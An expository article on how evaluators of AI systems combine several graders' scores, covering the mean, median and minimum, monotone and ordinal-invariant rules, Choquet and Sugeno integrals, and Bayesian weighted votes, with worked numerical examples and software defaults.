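# Combining the scores of several graders with non-parametric and monotone rules

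## Why several graders' scores must be combined

Evaluators of AI systems often have more than one grader, each a person or a language model, score the same output, because any single grader makes mistakes and has biases. The graders seldom agree exactly. An aggregation rule is a function that combines their scores for an output into one score, and the choice of rule can determine whether the output passes.

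Suppose three graders score an answer 2, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and an answer passes if its combined score is at least 4. The answer fails under the mean, which is 3.67, passes under the median (the middle score), which is 4, and fails under the minimum, which is 2. If the pass mark were 3.5, the answer would also pass under the mean, but the other two results would stay the same. The median is at least 4 exactly when two or more of the three graders give 4 or more, while the minimum is at least 4 only when all three do. The mean allows a high score to make up for a low one, but here the 5 is only one point above the pass mark of 4, while the 2 is two points below it.

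### Where several scores come from

The most familiar graders are human annotators. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used three datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item. Panels of different language models are now common too. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated consultations between lawyers and clients, used GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as graders.

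A single model can also supply several scores. Providers usually run models with some randomness, so grades for borderline answers can change from one run to the next, as *Model Grading*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, warns. Turning the randomness down reduces this variation but does not always remove it. A model can also be prompted to grade in different roles. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) used a rigorous, a lenient and a contrarian juror. Repeated sampling averages out the randomness, but it does not remove a preference that the model has in every run.

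Some panels mix people and models, such as one physician and two language models scoring medical advice. The same arithmetic works for these panels, but the evaluator has an obvious reason to ask whether the three scores should count equally.

### The same question or different criteria

In each of these settings, the graders answer the same question about the output. An evaluation may instead have one grader score accuracy, another safety and a third style. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) covers both uses in one mathematical framework, but disagreement means something different in each. If three graders all score safety and give 2, 9 and 9 out of 10, the 2 may be a mistake, and the median of 9 is a defensible summary. If the 2 is for safety and the 9s are for accuracy and style, all three scores may be correct, and the median of 9 hides an unsafe answer.

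OpenAI's *Graders*, which documents a feature the company is retiring, gives a simple example of combining criteria. One grader compares a name with the correct name, allowing partial credit, and another checks an email address for an exact match. The combined score is the average of the two, so an output with the wrong address scores at most 0.5.

Many pipelines combine scores both across graders and across criteria. Bousetouane's default takes the median across jurors for each criterion and then the mean across criteria. Zhang and colleagues also pool their graders' scores and average pairs of component measures. The order of the steps can change the result. For example, if three graders score two criteria out of 10 and give 2 and 9, 4 and 4, and 9 and 2, the median for each criterion is 4, so the final mean is 4. If the evaluator first averages each grader's two scores, the results are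 5.5, 4 and 5.5, with a median of 5.5. Combining the graders' scores for each criterion first lets a reader see which criterion the output failed.

### How panels of models came into use

Before evaluators used panels, they mostly relied on one large model, usually GPT-4, as an "LLM judge". Researchers then found that such models tended to favour their own outputs. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed a panel of three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). They acknowledged earlier work that used several model judges, and the older practice of pooling human judgements to reduce individual error.

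They used two pooling rules. For question answering, where each model returned "correct" or "incorrect", they used "max voting". Taken literally, that would mark an answer correct if just one of the three models did, but their discussion of whether a panel produces a clear majority suggests that they meant the most common verdict. For the Chatbot Arena task, where models scored on a scale from 1 to 5, they took the average, because three graders often produced no clear majority. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a study of panels in which some graders fail, describes the original panel as reporting the arithmetic mean, which is true only of the Chatbot Arena task.

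The results were good, but less one-sided than the title might suggest. Verga and colleagues measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the panel reached 0.763 and GPT-4 reached 0.627. Part of that gap came from the prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink the task raised its kappa to 0.725. On one version of HotpotQA, Haiku alone scored 0.873 and the panel 0.867. On Chatbot Arena, the panel's ranking of models correlated better with the public ranking than GPT-4's did (a Kendall's tau of 0.778 against 0.667), but with nine models to rank, the difference amounts to two pairs out of 36. The case for the panel also rested on price, as it cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4 Turbo.

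The human labels in that study were also combined by a rule. Three annotators labelled each Natural Questions answer, and the majority label became the reference label, which was treated as correct. A different rule for combining the annotators' labels would have changed the reference labels against which the models were judged.

More recently, Kohli found that nine frontier models together carried only about as much information as two independent voters, and that the best single model did at least as well as the full panel. Panels have still become more common, and they use a variety of rules to combine scores. For example, *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) describes committees that accept a generated database query only when every model approves it, which is the minimum rule applied to pass/fail votes.

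In *DLawBench*, Zhang and colleagues exclude a grader when the model under test comes from the grader's own developer, so the rule for combining scores depends on the model. They take the median when all three graders remain and the mean when two do. If three graders mark an item 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. Such differences may not cancel over many items. Suppose each grader independently marks an item 1 with probability p. The mean of two graders then averages p, while the median of three averages 3p² − 2p³, the probability that at least two of them mark it 1. For p = 0.7 the figures are 0.70 and 0.784; for p = 0.3 they are 0.30 and 0.216. Real graders are not independent, which shrinks the gap, but mixing the two rules in one table could still shift some models relative to others for reasons unrelated to their answers.

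### What evaluation software does by default

Many evaluators never choose a rule and use their software's default instead. With several model graders, Inspect's default is to return a grade only if more than half of them give it. UK AISI previously made the default the most frequent grade, which need not be a majority, and still offers that rule as an option. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers*, part of the Inspect documentation, still shows the older rule when outlining how the graders work, so it is safer to set the rule by name. Inspect can also keep each grader's score without combining them.

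*Grader*, Microsoft's documentation for the panel grader in its evaluation tool Vally, lists the mean as the default and the median, the minimum and a majority vote as alternatives. TruLens' *LLM Jury* also has the mean as the default, but recommends starting with three graders and either the median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With three graders, the median and the trimmed mean are the same, since only the middle score is left.

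With the default settings, the answer scored 2, 4 and 5 would therefore fail a pass mark of 4 in Vally or TruLens but pass in Inspect, where the same three opinions would be recorded as one "incorrect" and two "correct" grades.

A less visible part of the combining rule is how it handles missing grades. Vally drops a grader that times out or returns something unreadable, then combines the remaining scores. Under the minimum rule, losing the grader who gave 2 in the opening example would raise the combined score from 2 to 4, even though no grader had changed its score. Inspect still counts the missing grader, so on a panel of three the other two must agree or the output goes unscored.

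### Properties of a rule

Three properties help in comparing rules, and Marichal gives standard definitions of them. Write A(x₁, …, xₙ) for the combined score of n graders.

- A rule is monotone if the combined score never falls when one or more graders raise their scores and none lowers theirs. In symbols, if xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every grader i, then A(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ A(y₁, …, yₙ).
- A rule is symmetric if the graders are interchangeable, so that swapping their scores leaves the result alone.
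- A rule is idempotent if it returns a unanimous score unchanged: A(x, …, x) = x.

| Rule | Result for 2, 4, 5 | Monotone | Symmetric | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.67 | yes | yes | yes |
| Median | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimum | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Weighted mean (weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 3.2 | yes | no | yes |
| Majority vote at a pass mark of 4 (1 = pass, 0 = fail) | 1 | yes | yes | no |
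| Most frequent score | none (three-way tie) | no | yes | yes |
| Mean after dropping scores more than 2 points from the median | 3.67 | no | yes | yes |

A monotone rule can leave the result unchanged when one grader's score rises. If the first grader moves from 2 to 3, the mean rises but the median stays at 4. A rule that is both monotone and idempotent always gives a result between the panel's lowest and highest scores. If we replace every score with the lowest one, the result is that lowest score, because the rule is idempotent. Restoring the real scores cannot lower the result, because the rule is monotone. The same argument with the highest score gives the upper limit.

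The two rules that fail to be monotone both look reasonable. The first discards outliers before averaging, which is a common precaution. If three graders give 2, 2 and 4, the median is 2, the 4 is just within the permitted distance, and the mean is 2.67. If the third grader raises the 4 to a 5, the rule discards that score and the result drops to 2. The second rule, which takes the most frequent score, can also lower the result when a grader raises a score, provided there are more than two grades. Five graders who give 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3 produce a 3, but if two of those who gave 3 change to 4 and 5, the result is 1. Inspect's majority rule would leave the changed scores without a result, so the failure would at least be visible. Software does not necessarily prevent rules that aren't monotone. The formulas in OpenAI's combined graders may include subtraction, so a user can write one in which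 a higher grade lowers the total.

### Two senses of "non-parametric"

Statisticians call a method non-parametric when it assumes neither a particular family of error distributions nor a fixed formula with a few fitted numbers. Two quite different procedures for combining scores fit this definition.

One way to combine scores is to use a fixed rule, which needs no model of the graders' errors and has nothing to estimate. An evaluator can take the median of 2, 4 and 5 without assuming that errors follow a bell curve, and without any examples for which the right score is known. How close the median is to the true quality still depends on the graders, since no rule can recover the truth from three people who share the same misconception.

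The other is a function fitted to data and restricted only in its shape. Here the evaluator has outputs with both panel scores and reference labels, and looks for the function that best predicts the labels from the scores. A parametric approach might fit a weighted mean, which has three weights for three graders. A non-parametric approach can give every combination of scores its own value, provided that the values never fall as the scores rise. The standard example is isotonic regression, the least-squares fit among all non-decreasing functions. This flexibility requires more labelled data. Three graders on a five-point scale can produce 125 combinations, or 35 if the graders are interchangeable, and most evaluations have few labelled examples for each. The monotone requirement makes up for much of this shortage, because a label for one combination limits the values that higher and lower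 combinations can have.

### Why a rule should be monotone

Monotonicity matters because if every grader scores one output at least as high as another, no grader gives a reason to rank the first output lower. A rule that does so anyway is hard to defend to the people who built the system or to those who rely on the result. The fault also matters when developers revise a system to improve its combined score. Under the outlier rule above, a revision that raised one grader's score and lowered none could reduce the combined score, which would give the developers an incentive to undo it. This argument assumes that a grader's higher score is never evidence of lower quality, which an evaluator may need to check.

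When graders disagree about which output is better, monotonicity doesn't determine which should get the higher combined score. For example, three graders might score one output 2, 4 and 5 and another 3, 3 and 5, so that the first grader prefers the second output and the second grader prefers the first. The two means are equal, the median is higher for the first output, and the minimum is higher for the second, yet all three rules are monotone. The choice among them must depend on other considerations, starting with whether the distance between 2 and 3 on the scale means the same as the distance between 3 and 4.

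## What the score scale allows

The distance between 2 and 3 on a scale equals the distance between 3 and 4 only if the scale's definition makes them equal. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the grades has meaning. On an interval scale, equal differences in score mean equal differences in quality, just as equal differences in degrees Celsius mean equal differences in temperature. The blog post *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) calls data ordinal when their metadata (the information that comes with the numbers) specify only an order among the values. In an evaluation, that information is mainly the rubric. A rubric with the grades "bad, weak, fair, good, excellent" defines an order, while one that awards a point for each of five equally important facts comes much closer to an interval scale.

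### A change of labels

Suppose three graders give answer A the grades 2, 2 and 5, and answer B the grades 3, 3 and 4. If the grades are ordinal, the evaluator could equally write the top grade as 7 instead of 5, since 7 also comes after 4.

| Rule | A (2, 2, 5) | B (3, 3, 4) | A with 5 relabelled as 7 | B after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
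| Minimum | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Maximum | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The new label puts A's mean ahead of B's, although no grader has changed their opinion of either answer. The other three rules rank the answers as before.

Which answer has the higher mean depends on how much each step of the scale is worth, and counting the graders who reach each grade shows why. Three graders give B at least a 3 and only one gives A at least a 3, so B leads by two graders on the step from 2 to 3. The answers are level on the step from 3 to 4, because one grader gives each at least a 4. A leads by one grader on the step from 4 to 5. A therefore has the higher mean if the step from 4 to 5 is worth more than twice as much as the step from 2 to 3. An evaluator who ranks B first by its mean assumes that the top step is worth no more than twice as much.

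Relabelling the scores can reverse the order of two means even when the labels at the two ends of the scale are fixed. Marichal and Mesiar (2009) give an example in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*. The scores 3 and 5 have a mean of 4, and the scores 1 and 8 have a mean of 4.5. If 3 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 7, the first mean rises to 5.5 while the second stays at 4.5.

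In these examples the evaluator changes the labels after grading. With language models, the labels in the prompt can also affect the grades themselves. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had models score 1,600 news summaries on a five-point scale labelled 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7, and reports that the choice of range biased the scores. The main models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size for current graders. An evaluator should still use the same labels for every grader.

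### Rules for ordinal grades

A rule for ordinal grades should not depend on the labels. Relabelling the scores and then combining them should give the same result as combining them and then relabelling. Writing F for the rule, since A now stands for an answer, the condition is

F(φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ)) = φ(F(x₁, …, xₙ)) for every strictly increasing relabelling φ.

Marichal and Mesiar survey the proven results on rules of this kind. If scores can take any value in an open interval, a monotone rule meets the condition exactly when it is a lattice polynomial, which is a formula that combines the graders' scores using only minimum and maximum. If the graders are also interchangeable, the rule must be an order statistic, which means it always returns the score at a fixed rank, such as the lowest or second lowest.

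The case of two graders shows how the proof works. Suppose the first grader gives 2, the second gives 4, and the rule returns 3. Some relabelling leaves 2 and 4 unchanged and moves 3 to 3.5. The inputs are the same, so the rule still returns 3, but the condition requires 3.5. Any other result except 2 or 4 leads to the same contradiction, so the rule can only return one of the two scores. Relabelling can also turn 2 and 4 into any other pair in the same order, so if the rule picks the lower score here, it does so whenever the first grader gives the lower score. The evaluator makes one choice for that case and another for the case where the second grader gives the lower score, which makes four possible rules: the first grader's score, the second grader's score, the minimum and the maximum. Only the minimum and the maximum treat the graders alike.

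By the same reasoning, when three interchangeable graders give three different scores, a rule must always pick the lowest, always the middle or always the highest. Monotonicity then determines the result when some scores are equal. For example, if a rule picks the middle of three different scores, its result for 2, 2 and 5 must be 2 or 5. That result cannot exceed the result for 2, 3 and 5, which is 3, so it must be 2. Without monotonicity, a rule could handle ties differently. For example, a rule that picks the most frequent score, or the lowest of them if several are equally frequent, satisfies the relabelling condition but is not an order statistic.

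If the graders need not be interchangeable, there are 18 lattice polynomials for three of them. Each one corresponds to a list of groups whose agreement is sufficient: the result reaches a grade exactly when every member of some group on the list gives at least that grade. For the median of three, the list contains every pair, so

median(x₁, x₂, x₃) = max(min(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₃), min(x₂, x₃)).

For a panel of one physician and two models, an evaluator might let the result reach a given score only if the physician and at least one model gave that score or higher. This rule is min(physician, max(model 1, model 2)). If the physician gives 4 and the models give 2 and 5, the result is 4. If the physician gives 2, the models cannot raise the result above 2. Rules like this let an evaluator treat graders unequally without assuming anything about the distances between scores.

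An evaluator might also want the combined score to reverse when the scale is reversed, for example when graders score faults instead of merits. The minimum and the maximum fail this condition because reversing the scale swaps them. Marichal and Mesiar show that, for an odd number of graders, the median is the only order statistic that meets it.

The theorems cover rules that work in the same way on every ordinal scale, however many grades it has. An evaluator with one fixed five-point scale has more freedom, because a table can assign a separate result to each of the 25 pairs of grades that two graders can give. There are 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) such tables, though most are not monotone. One table might take the higher grade but cap the result at "weak" if either grader says "bad". This rule uses no distances between grades, but it is not an order statistic, because it combines "bad" and "excellent"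 into "weak", which neither grader gave. The evaluator has to justify the cap by what "bad" means in the rubric, or learn the table from labelled examples.

### Panels with an even number of graders

The usual median of an even number of scores is the midpoint of the two middle scores, which is not an order statistic. If four graders give an answer 2, 2, 5 and 5, its median is 3.5, so it ranks below an answer that all four score 4. Relabeling the top grade from 5 to 7 raises the median to 4.5 and reverses the ranking. An evaluator who chooses the median because the grades are ordinal therefore still averages two scores whenever the panel has an even number of graders.

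A panel with an odd number of graders has a single middle score. With an even number, the evaluator can take the lower median, which is the lower of the two middle scores. On a panel of four, the lower median is at or above a given grade only if at least three graders gave that grade or higher, while the upper median needs only two. If the scores are 2, 2, 5 and 5, the lower median is 2 and the upper median is 5, so the evaluator should choose between them before seeing the scores. The lower median suits a safety evaluation because an evenly split panel then counts against the output.

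With two graders, the lower median is the minimum, so a panel that shrinks from three graders to two has no neutral way to combine ordinal grades. *DLawBench* takes the mean of the two remaining graders when it excludes the third. When the marks are 0 and 1, this mean is the share of graders who gave a 1, and it does not require an assumption about equal spacing because the scale has only one step. On a five-point scale, taking the mean would assume that the grades are equally spaced.

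### Rules for interval grades

On an interval scale, the evaluator can change only the zero and the unit, so the permitted relabellings are φ(x) = rx + s with r > 0. These relabellings never change which of two sets of scores has the higher mean, because the mean changes in the same way as the scores. For example, doubling every score and adding 3 also doubles the mean and adds 3. They can change which set has the higher geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. The geometric mean of 2 and 3 (2.45) is higher than that of 1 and 5 (2.24), but adding 10 to every score reverses the order (12.49 against 12.85).

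Software can impose an interval scale on grades through the numbers it assigns to them. *UQLM* (2025), a package for estimating how far to trust a language model's answers, codes five-point grades as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and returns the panel's average, minimum and median. It also offers a three-grade scale that places "uncertain" halfway between "incorrect" and "correct". The spacing of these codes affects the average but not the order of the grades.

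Many rules besides the mean satisfy the interval condition, including trimmed means and every order statistic. Marichal reduces them to three by adding a requirement called bisymmetry. Suppose three graders each score the same answer in three runs. The evaluator can combine each grader's runs first and then combine the graders, or combine the graders within each run and then combine the runs. A bisymmetric rule gives the same final result either way, for every such table. The median does not:

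| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Median for the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Grader 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Median for the run | 4 | 2 | 2 | |

The median of the graders' medians is 4, while the median of the runs' medians is 2. The mean (2.89), minimum (2) and maximum (4) are the same in either order. Marichal shows that the minimum, maximum and arithmetic mean are the only monotone, symmetric and bisymmetric rules that respect an interval scale. If the graders need not be interchangeable, weighted means and the minimum or maximum of a chosen subset of the panel also qualify.

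This result supports the mean less strongly than the ordinal theorem supports order statistics. Bisymmetry matters when an evaluator has no reason to combine runs first or graders first. If the procedure fixes the order in advance, there is only one result, and the median and the trimmed mean can still be used on an interval scale.

### Weights for positions and for groups

Three families of rules extend the mean and the order statistics, and all are monotone. An ordered weighted average sorts the scores and gives each position a fixed weight:

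OWA(x) = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎,

where x₍₁₎ is the lowest score and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. With weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the scores 2, 4 and 5 give 3.2. A weighted mean gives the weights to particular graders, so it would rise to 4.1 if the first grader gave 5, the second 4 and the third 2. The ordered weighted average would stay at 3.2, because it ignores who gave which score. The mean, the trimmed mean and all order statistics are special cases. Unless one position has all the weight, the rule adds up differences between grades and therefore needs an interval scale.

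The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives a weight μ to every group of graders. The weight is 0 for the empty group and 1 for the whole panel, and adding a member never lowers it. The combined score is

C(x) = x₍₁₎ + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ (x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₋₁₎) · μ(graders who score at least x₍ᵢ₎).

The Choquet integral starts from the lowest score and adds each increase to the next score, multiplied by the weight of the group of graders who scored at least that high. Suppose a physician scores an answer 2 and two similar models score it 4 and 5. Each model has a weight of 0.4, but because they tend to make the same mistakes, the evaluator gives the pair a weight of only 0.5. The result is 2 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 = 3.4. If the pair's weight were 0.8, the sum of their separate weights, the result would be 4.0. A weighted mean cannot make this correction, because the weight of a group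 is always the sum of its members' weights. However, the evaluator has to set many more weights for the Choquet integral, six for three graders and 30 for five. Like most ordered weighted averages, it generally requires an interval scale.

The Sugeno integral, which Michio Sugeno proposed in 1974, replaces the addition and multiplication with comparisons:

S(x) = maxᵢ min(x₍ᵢ₎, μ(graders in positions i to n)).

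The Sugeno integral's weights must lie on the same scale as the scores. On a five-point scale, each weight is a cap, the highest result that a group of graders can support by itself. Suppose the cap is 5 for the whole panel, 3 for the two models without the physician, and 2 for a single model. If the physician gives a 2 and the models give a 4 and a 5, the result is the largest of min(2, 5), min(4, 3) and min(5, 2), which is 3. Both models give higher grades than the physician, but together they can raise the result only to their cap of 3. The rule suits ordinal grades, provided that an evaluator who relabels the scale relabels the caps too. If every cap is either the bottom or the top grade, the Sugeno integral becomes a lattice polynomial.

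### Whether the graders share a scale

All the relabellings so far apply to the whole panel at once. The theorems therefore assume that the graders use the grades in the same way, so that one grader's 4 is higher than another's 3. Even the minimum depends on this assumption. Suppose the first grader gives A a 2 and B a 4, while the second gives A a 5 and B a 3. The minimum is 2 for A and 3 for B, so B is ahead. If the first grader were more lenient, and gave 4 instead of 2 and 5 instead of 4, the minimum would be 4 for A and 3 for B. A would then be ahead, although the first grader still prefers B and the second grader's scores are the same.

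Marichal and Mesiar show that almost no rules remain if each grader's scale can be stretched separately. On an open scale, a rule whose comparisons stay the same under every such stretching must always return one particular grader's score if it leaves unanimous scores unchanged, and must give every output the same result if it treats the graders alike.

An evaluator who doubts that the graders share a scale can still make some comparisons. If every grader scores output B at least as high as output A, the evaluator can rank B at least as high, though many pairs will remain unranked. The evaluator can also use each grader's ranking of a whole set of outputs, for example by adding up how many outputs each grader places below A. This avoids the theorem because it uses more than A's own scores, but A's position relative to B can then depend on which other outputs are in the set. If all the graders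 mean the same thing by a pass, the evaluator can compare outputs by how many graders pass them, even when the other grades are not comparable. With additional data or assumptions, the evaluator can also estimate how each grader's scale differs and correct for it.

There is evidence that language models do not share a scale exactly. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. They analysed the answers with a many-facet Rasch model, in which the log-odds of choosing grade k over grade k − 1 are

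θ − δ − α − τₖ.

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the grader and τₖ is the threshold for grade k. The thresholds need not be equally spaced. The nine models differed in severity, so the same grade stood for different levels of hatefulness depending on which model gave it. The equation shifts the thresholds for each grader but keeps the same spacing for all of them, so it does not capture a grader who stretches one part of the scale.

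The thresholds also raised doubts about the grades, because those for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order. Some intermediate grades on these questions were therefore never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models nevertheless agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. High agreement therefore does not show that a panel is using all the grades as intended. People had trouble with some of these grades too, and the dataset's creators had already merged the five answers to the genocide question into two. The ranking of the comments was more robust, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916 between scores based on the models' answers and scores based on people's answers.

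### The case for the mean on a five-point scale

Methodologists have argued for decades about whether to average ordinal grades. Defenders of the mean reply to examples like A and B that statistical tests based on averages usually reach the right conclusion on such data. A more specific defence for small panels applies when the evaluator sorts each output's scores and one output is at least as high as the other in every position. Every monotone and symmetric rule, including the mean, then gives that output at least as high a result, however the grades are spaced.

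Three interchangeable graders using a five-point scale can give 35 different sets of scores, which form 595 pairs. In 455 of those pairs, one set is at least as high as the other in every position when both are sorted, so its mean is higher however the scale points are spaced. In 42 of the remaining 140 pairs, the means are equal. In the other 98, about one in six of all pairs, the mean ranks one set above the other, but a different spacing could reverse the order. The proportion in a real evaluation may be higher or lower, since some sets of scores are much more common than others.

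The mean also separates more outputs than the median does. Of the same 595 pairs, 42 tie on the mean and 112 tie on the median. Ties are a practical problem when the graders are language models, because their scores often bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 grader models on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred responses often scored above 8, and the rejected ones only slightly lower. Whether the mean is also more precise depends on how the graders err.

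The bunching that favours the mean is also a reason to distrust it. If graders fit most responses into the top few grades, a step near the top may cover a larger difference in quality than a step near the bottom, which is the kind of unevenness that reversed A and B. Collecting more scores will not help, because the spacing affects every average in the same way. Liddell and Kruschke warn in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that there is no sure way to detect such errors while treating the grades as measurements. A 2018 post with the same title compares two films' ratings. An analysis that treated the ratings as measurements strongly favoured one film, while an ordered-probit analysis, which estimates the thresholds between grades, strongly favoured the other and fitted the ratings much better.

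Item response models can justify averaging by placing scores on an interval scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a model's integer grade as a band on a hidden scale of quality. The data determine this scale except for its zero and unit, so it is an interval scale, but only if the assumed form of the graders' errors is right. Non-parametric methods are meant to avoid that assumption.

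Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, also object to averaging ordinal grades and propose a model with unequal thresholds. In their test on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, the corrected ranking of systems differed from the uncorrected one (Kendall's tau of 0.80). But the corrections were for response order, response length and the grader's preference for models from its own developer, so the test does not show how much the spacing between grades matters.

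An evaluator can instead check whether a conclusion depends on the spacing between grades, by reporting the share of each system's scores at or above each grade. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends reporting such rates across a range of thresholds, separately from how well the graders order the outputs. If one system has at least as large a share as the other at every grade, its mean will be at least as high under any spacing. If each system leads at some grades, the evaluator has to justify the relative sizes of the steps between grades before ranking the systems by their means.

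## When a higher grade should raise the combined score

The argument for monotone rules assumed that a higher score from a grader is never evidence of lower quality. An evaluator can test this by working out the probability that an output is good given all the graders' scores, and checking whether that probability can fall when one score rises while the others stay the same. If it can, no monotone rule makes the best use of the scores.

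### Pass and fail votes

Suppose each output is either good or bad, and each grader votes pass or fail. Let π be the share of good outputs, and let grader i be right with probability pᵢ on good and bad outputs alike. Assume conditional independence too, so that once we know whether the output is good, one grader's mistake tells us nothing about another's. A pass from grader i is then pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely for a good output as for a bad one, and a fail is (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ times as likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, π/(1 − π), by one of these ratios for each grader. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

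log-odds that the output is good = log(π/(1 − π)) + Σᵢ vᵢ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

where vᵢ is 1 for a pass and −1 for a fail.

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that when the graders' accuracies are known and good and bad outputs are equally common, no rule makes fewer errors than a weighted vote in which a grader of accuracy p has weight log(p/(1 − p)). This is because the weighted vote always picks the verdict under which the observed pattern of votes is more probable. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the first grader fails an output and the other two pass it, the log-odds are −1.39, so the output has only a 20% chance of being good.

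The weight is positive when p is above one half, zero at one half and negative below it. A grader who is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so a pass from this grader divides the odds by four. The best use of such a grader is to reverse the vote. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove that the error rate of the best rule is small exactly when the sum

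Φ = Σᵢ (pᵢ − ½) log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

is large. Graders with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8 each add 0.42 to this sum, while a grader who guesses adds nothing. The best a monotone rule can do with the first of them is to ignore the vote, which wastes as much information as ignoring a grader who is right 80% of the time.

Many graders make more mistakes on one kind of output than on the other, and for them accuracy is the wrong test. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give the general weight. If a grader passes good outputs with probability α and fails bad ones with probability β, changing the vote from fail to pass adds

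log(αβ / ((1 − α)(1 − β)))

to the log-odds. This is positive when α + β is above 1, which means that good outputs pass more often than bad ones. Suppose 90% of outputs are bad. A lenient grader who passes 95% of the good outputs and 70% of the bad ones is right only 36.5% of the time, but a pass still favours a good output, so reversing the vote would be a mistake. A harsh grader who passes 5% of the good outputs and 10% of the bad ones is right 81.5% of the time, and yet a pass from this grader is evidence of a bad output.

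An evaluator should be slow to reverse a grader's votes after only a few checks. A grader whose true accuracy is 0.6 has a 17% chance of getting four or fewer out of ten right, and reversing that grader's votes would lower their accuracy to 0.4. With 50 checks, the chance of scoring below half is about 6%. Small samples can also give a grader too much weight, because one who is right in all ten checks would get an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the observed accuracy minus one half, which stays between −½ and ½. It can still be negative, which reverses the grader's vote. Some theorists rule out negative weights from the start. In *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), for example, the intended weights are all 1 or more.

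When there is strong evidence that a grader does worse than chance, the cause is often a fault that can be found. The grader may have read the scale backwards, or the software may have recorded "no fault found" as a fail. Repairing the fault lets the evaluator give the grader a positive weight and use a monotone rule. It also avoids the risk that someone repairs it later without telling whoever set the weights.

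### Graded scores

With more than two grades, each grader contributes a separate ratio for each grade. Write Lᵢ(x) for the probability that grader i gives grade x to a good output, divided by the probability that the same grader gives x to a bad one. Under conditional independence,

log-odds that the output is good = log(π/(1 − π)) + Σᵢ log Lᵢ(xᵢ).

Raising one grader's score changes only that grader's term in this sum. If every Lᵢ is non-decreasing, a requirement statisticians call a monotone likelihood ratio, then raising a score never lowers the probability that the output is good. If some grader's ratio is lower at a higher grade, raising that grader's score to the higher grade lowers the probability, whatever scores the other graders gave.

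It asks for more than higher average scores for good outputs. Consider a grader with three grades:

| Grade | Share of good outputs | Share of bad outputs | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being good, if half of all outputs are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |

Good outputs average 2.5 and bad ones 1.9. Good outputs are more likely to get at least a 2 (0.9 against 0.5) and more likely to get a 3 (0.6 against 0.4). By any ordinary summary, this grader is useful and tends to give good outputs higher grades, but a 2 is still better evidence of a good output than a 3. With three such graders whose errors are independent, the scores 1, 2 and 2 give odds of 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8, or a 64% chance that the output is good. If the third grader gives a 3 instead, the odds fall to 0.9 and the chance to 47%.

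A grader who gives top marks to well-written but wrong outputs could produce this pattern. Suppose 40% of bad outputs are confident, well written and wrong, and the grader gives them all a 3. The other bad outputs have visible faults, and the grader gives five in six of them a 1 and the rest a 2, which produces the shares in the table. A 2 then usually means that the grader noticed a small flaw in a sound answer, whereas a 3 may mean that the grader did not notice any flaws.

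Whether a 3 is better evidence than a 2 depends as much on how common the fluent nonsense is as on the grader's habits. If fluent nonsense makes up a share f of bad outputs, the ratio is 0.6/f for a 3 and 1.8/(1 − f) for a 2, so a 3 is the better evidence only when f is below one quarter. The same grader can therefore satisfy the condition on one set of outputs and violate it on another. If developers train or select a system to score well with this grader, fluent nonsense is likely to make up more of the system's failures, and a check made beforehand may no longer hold.

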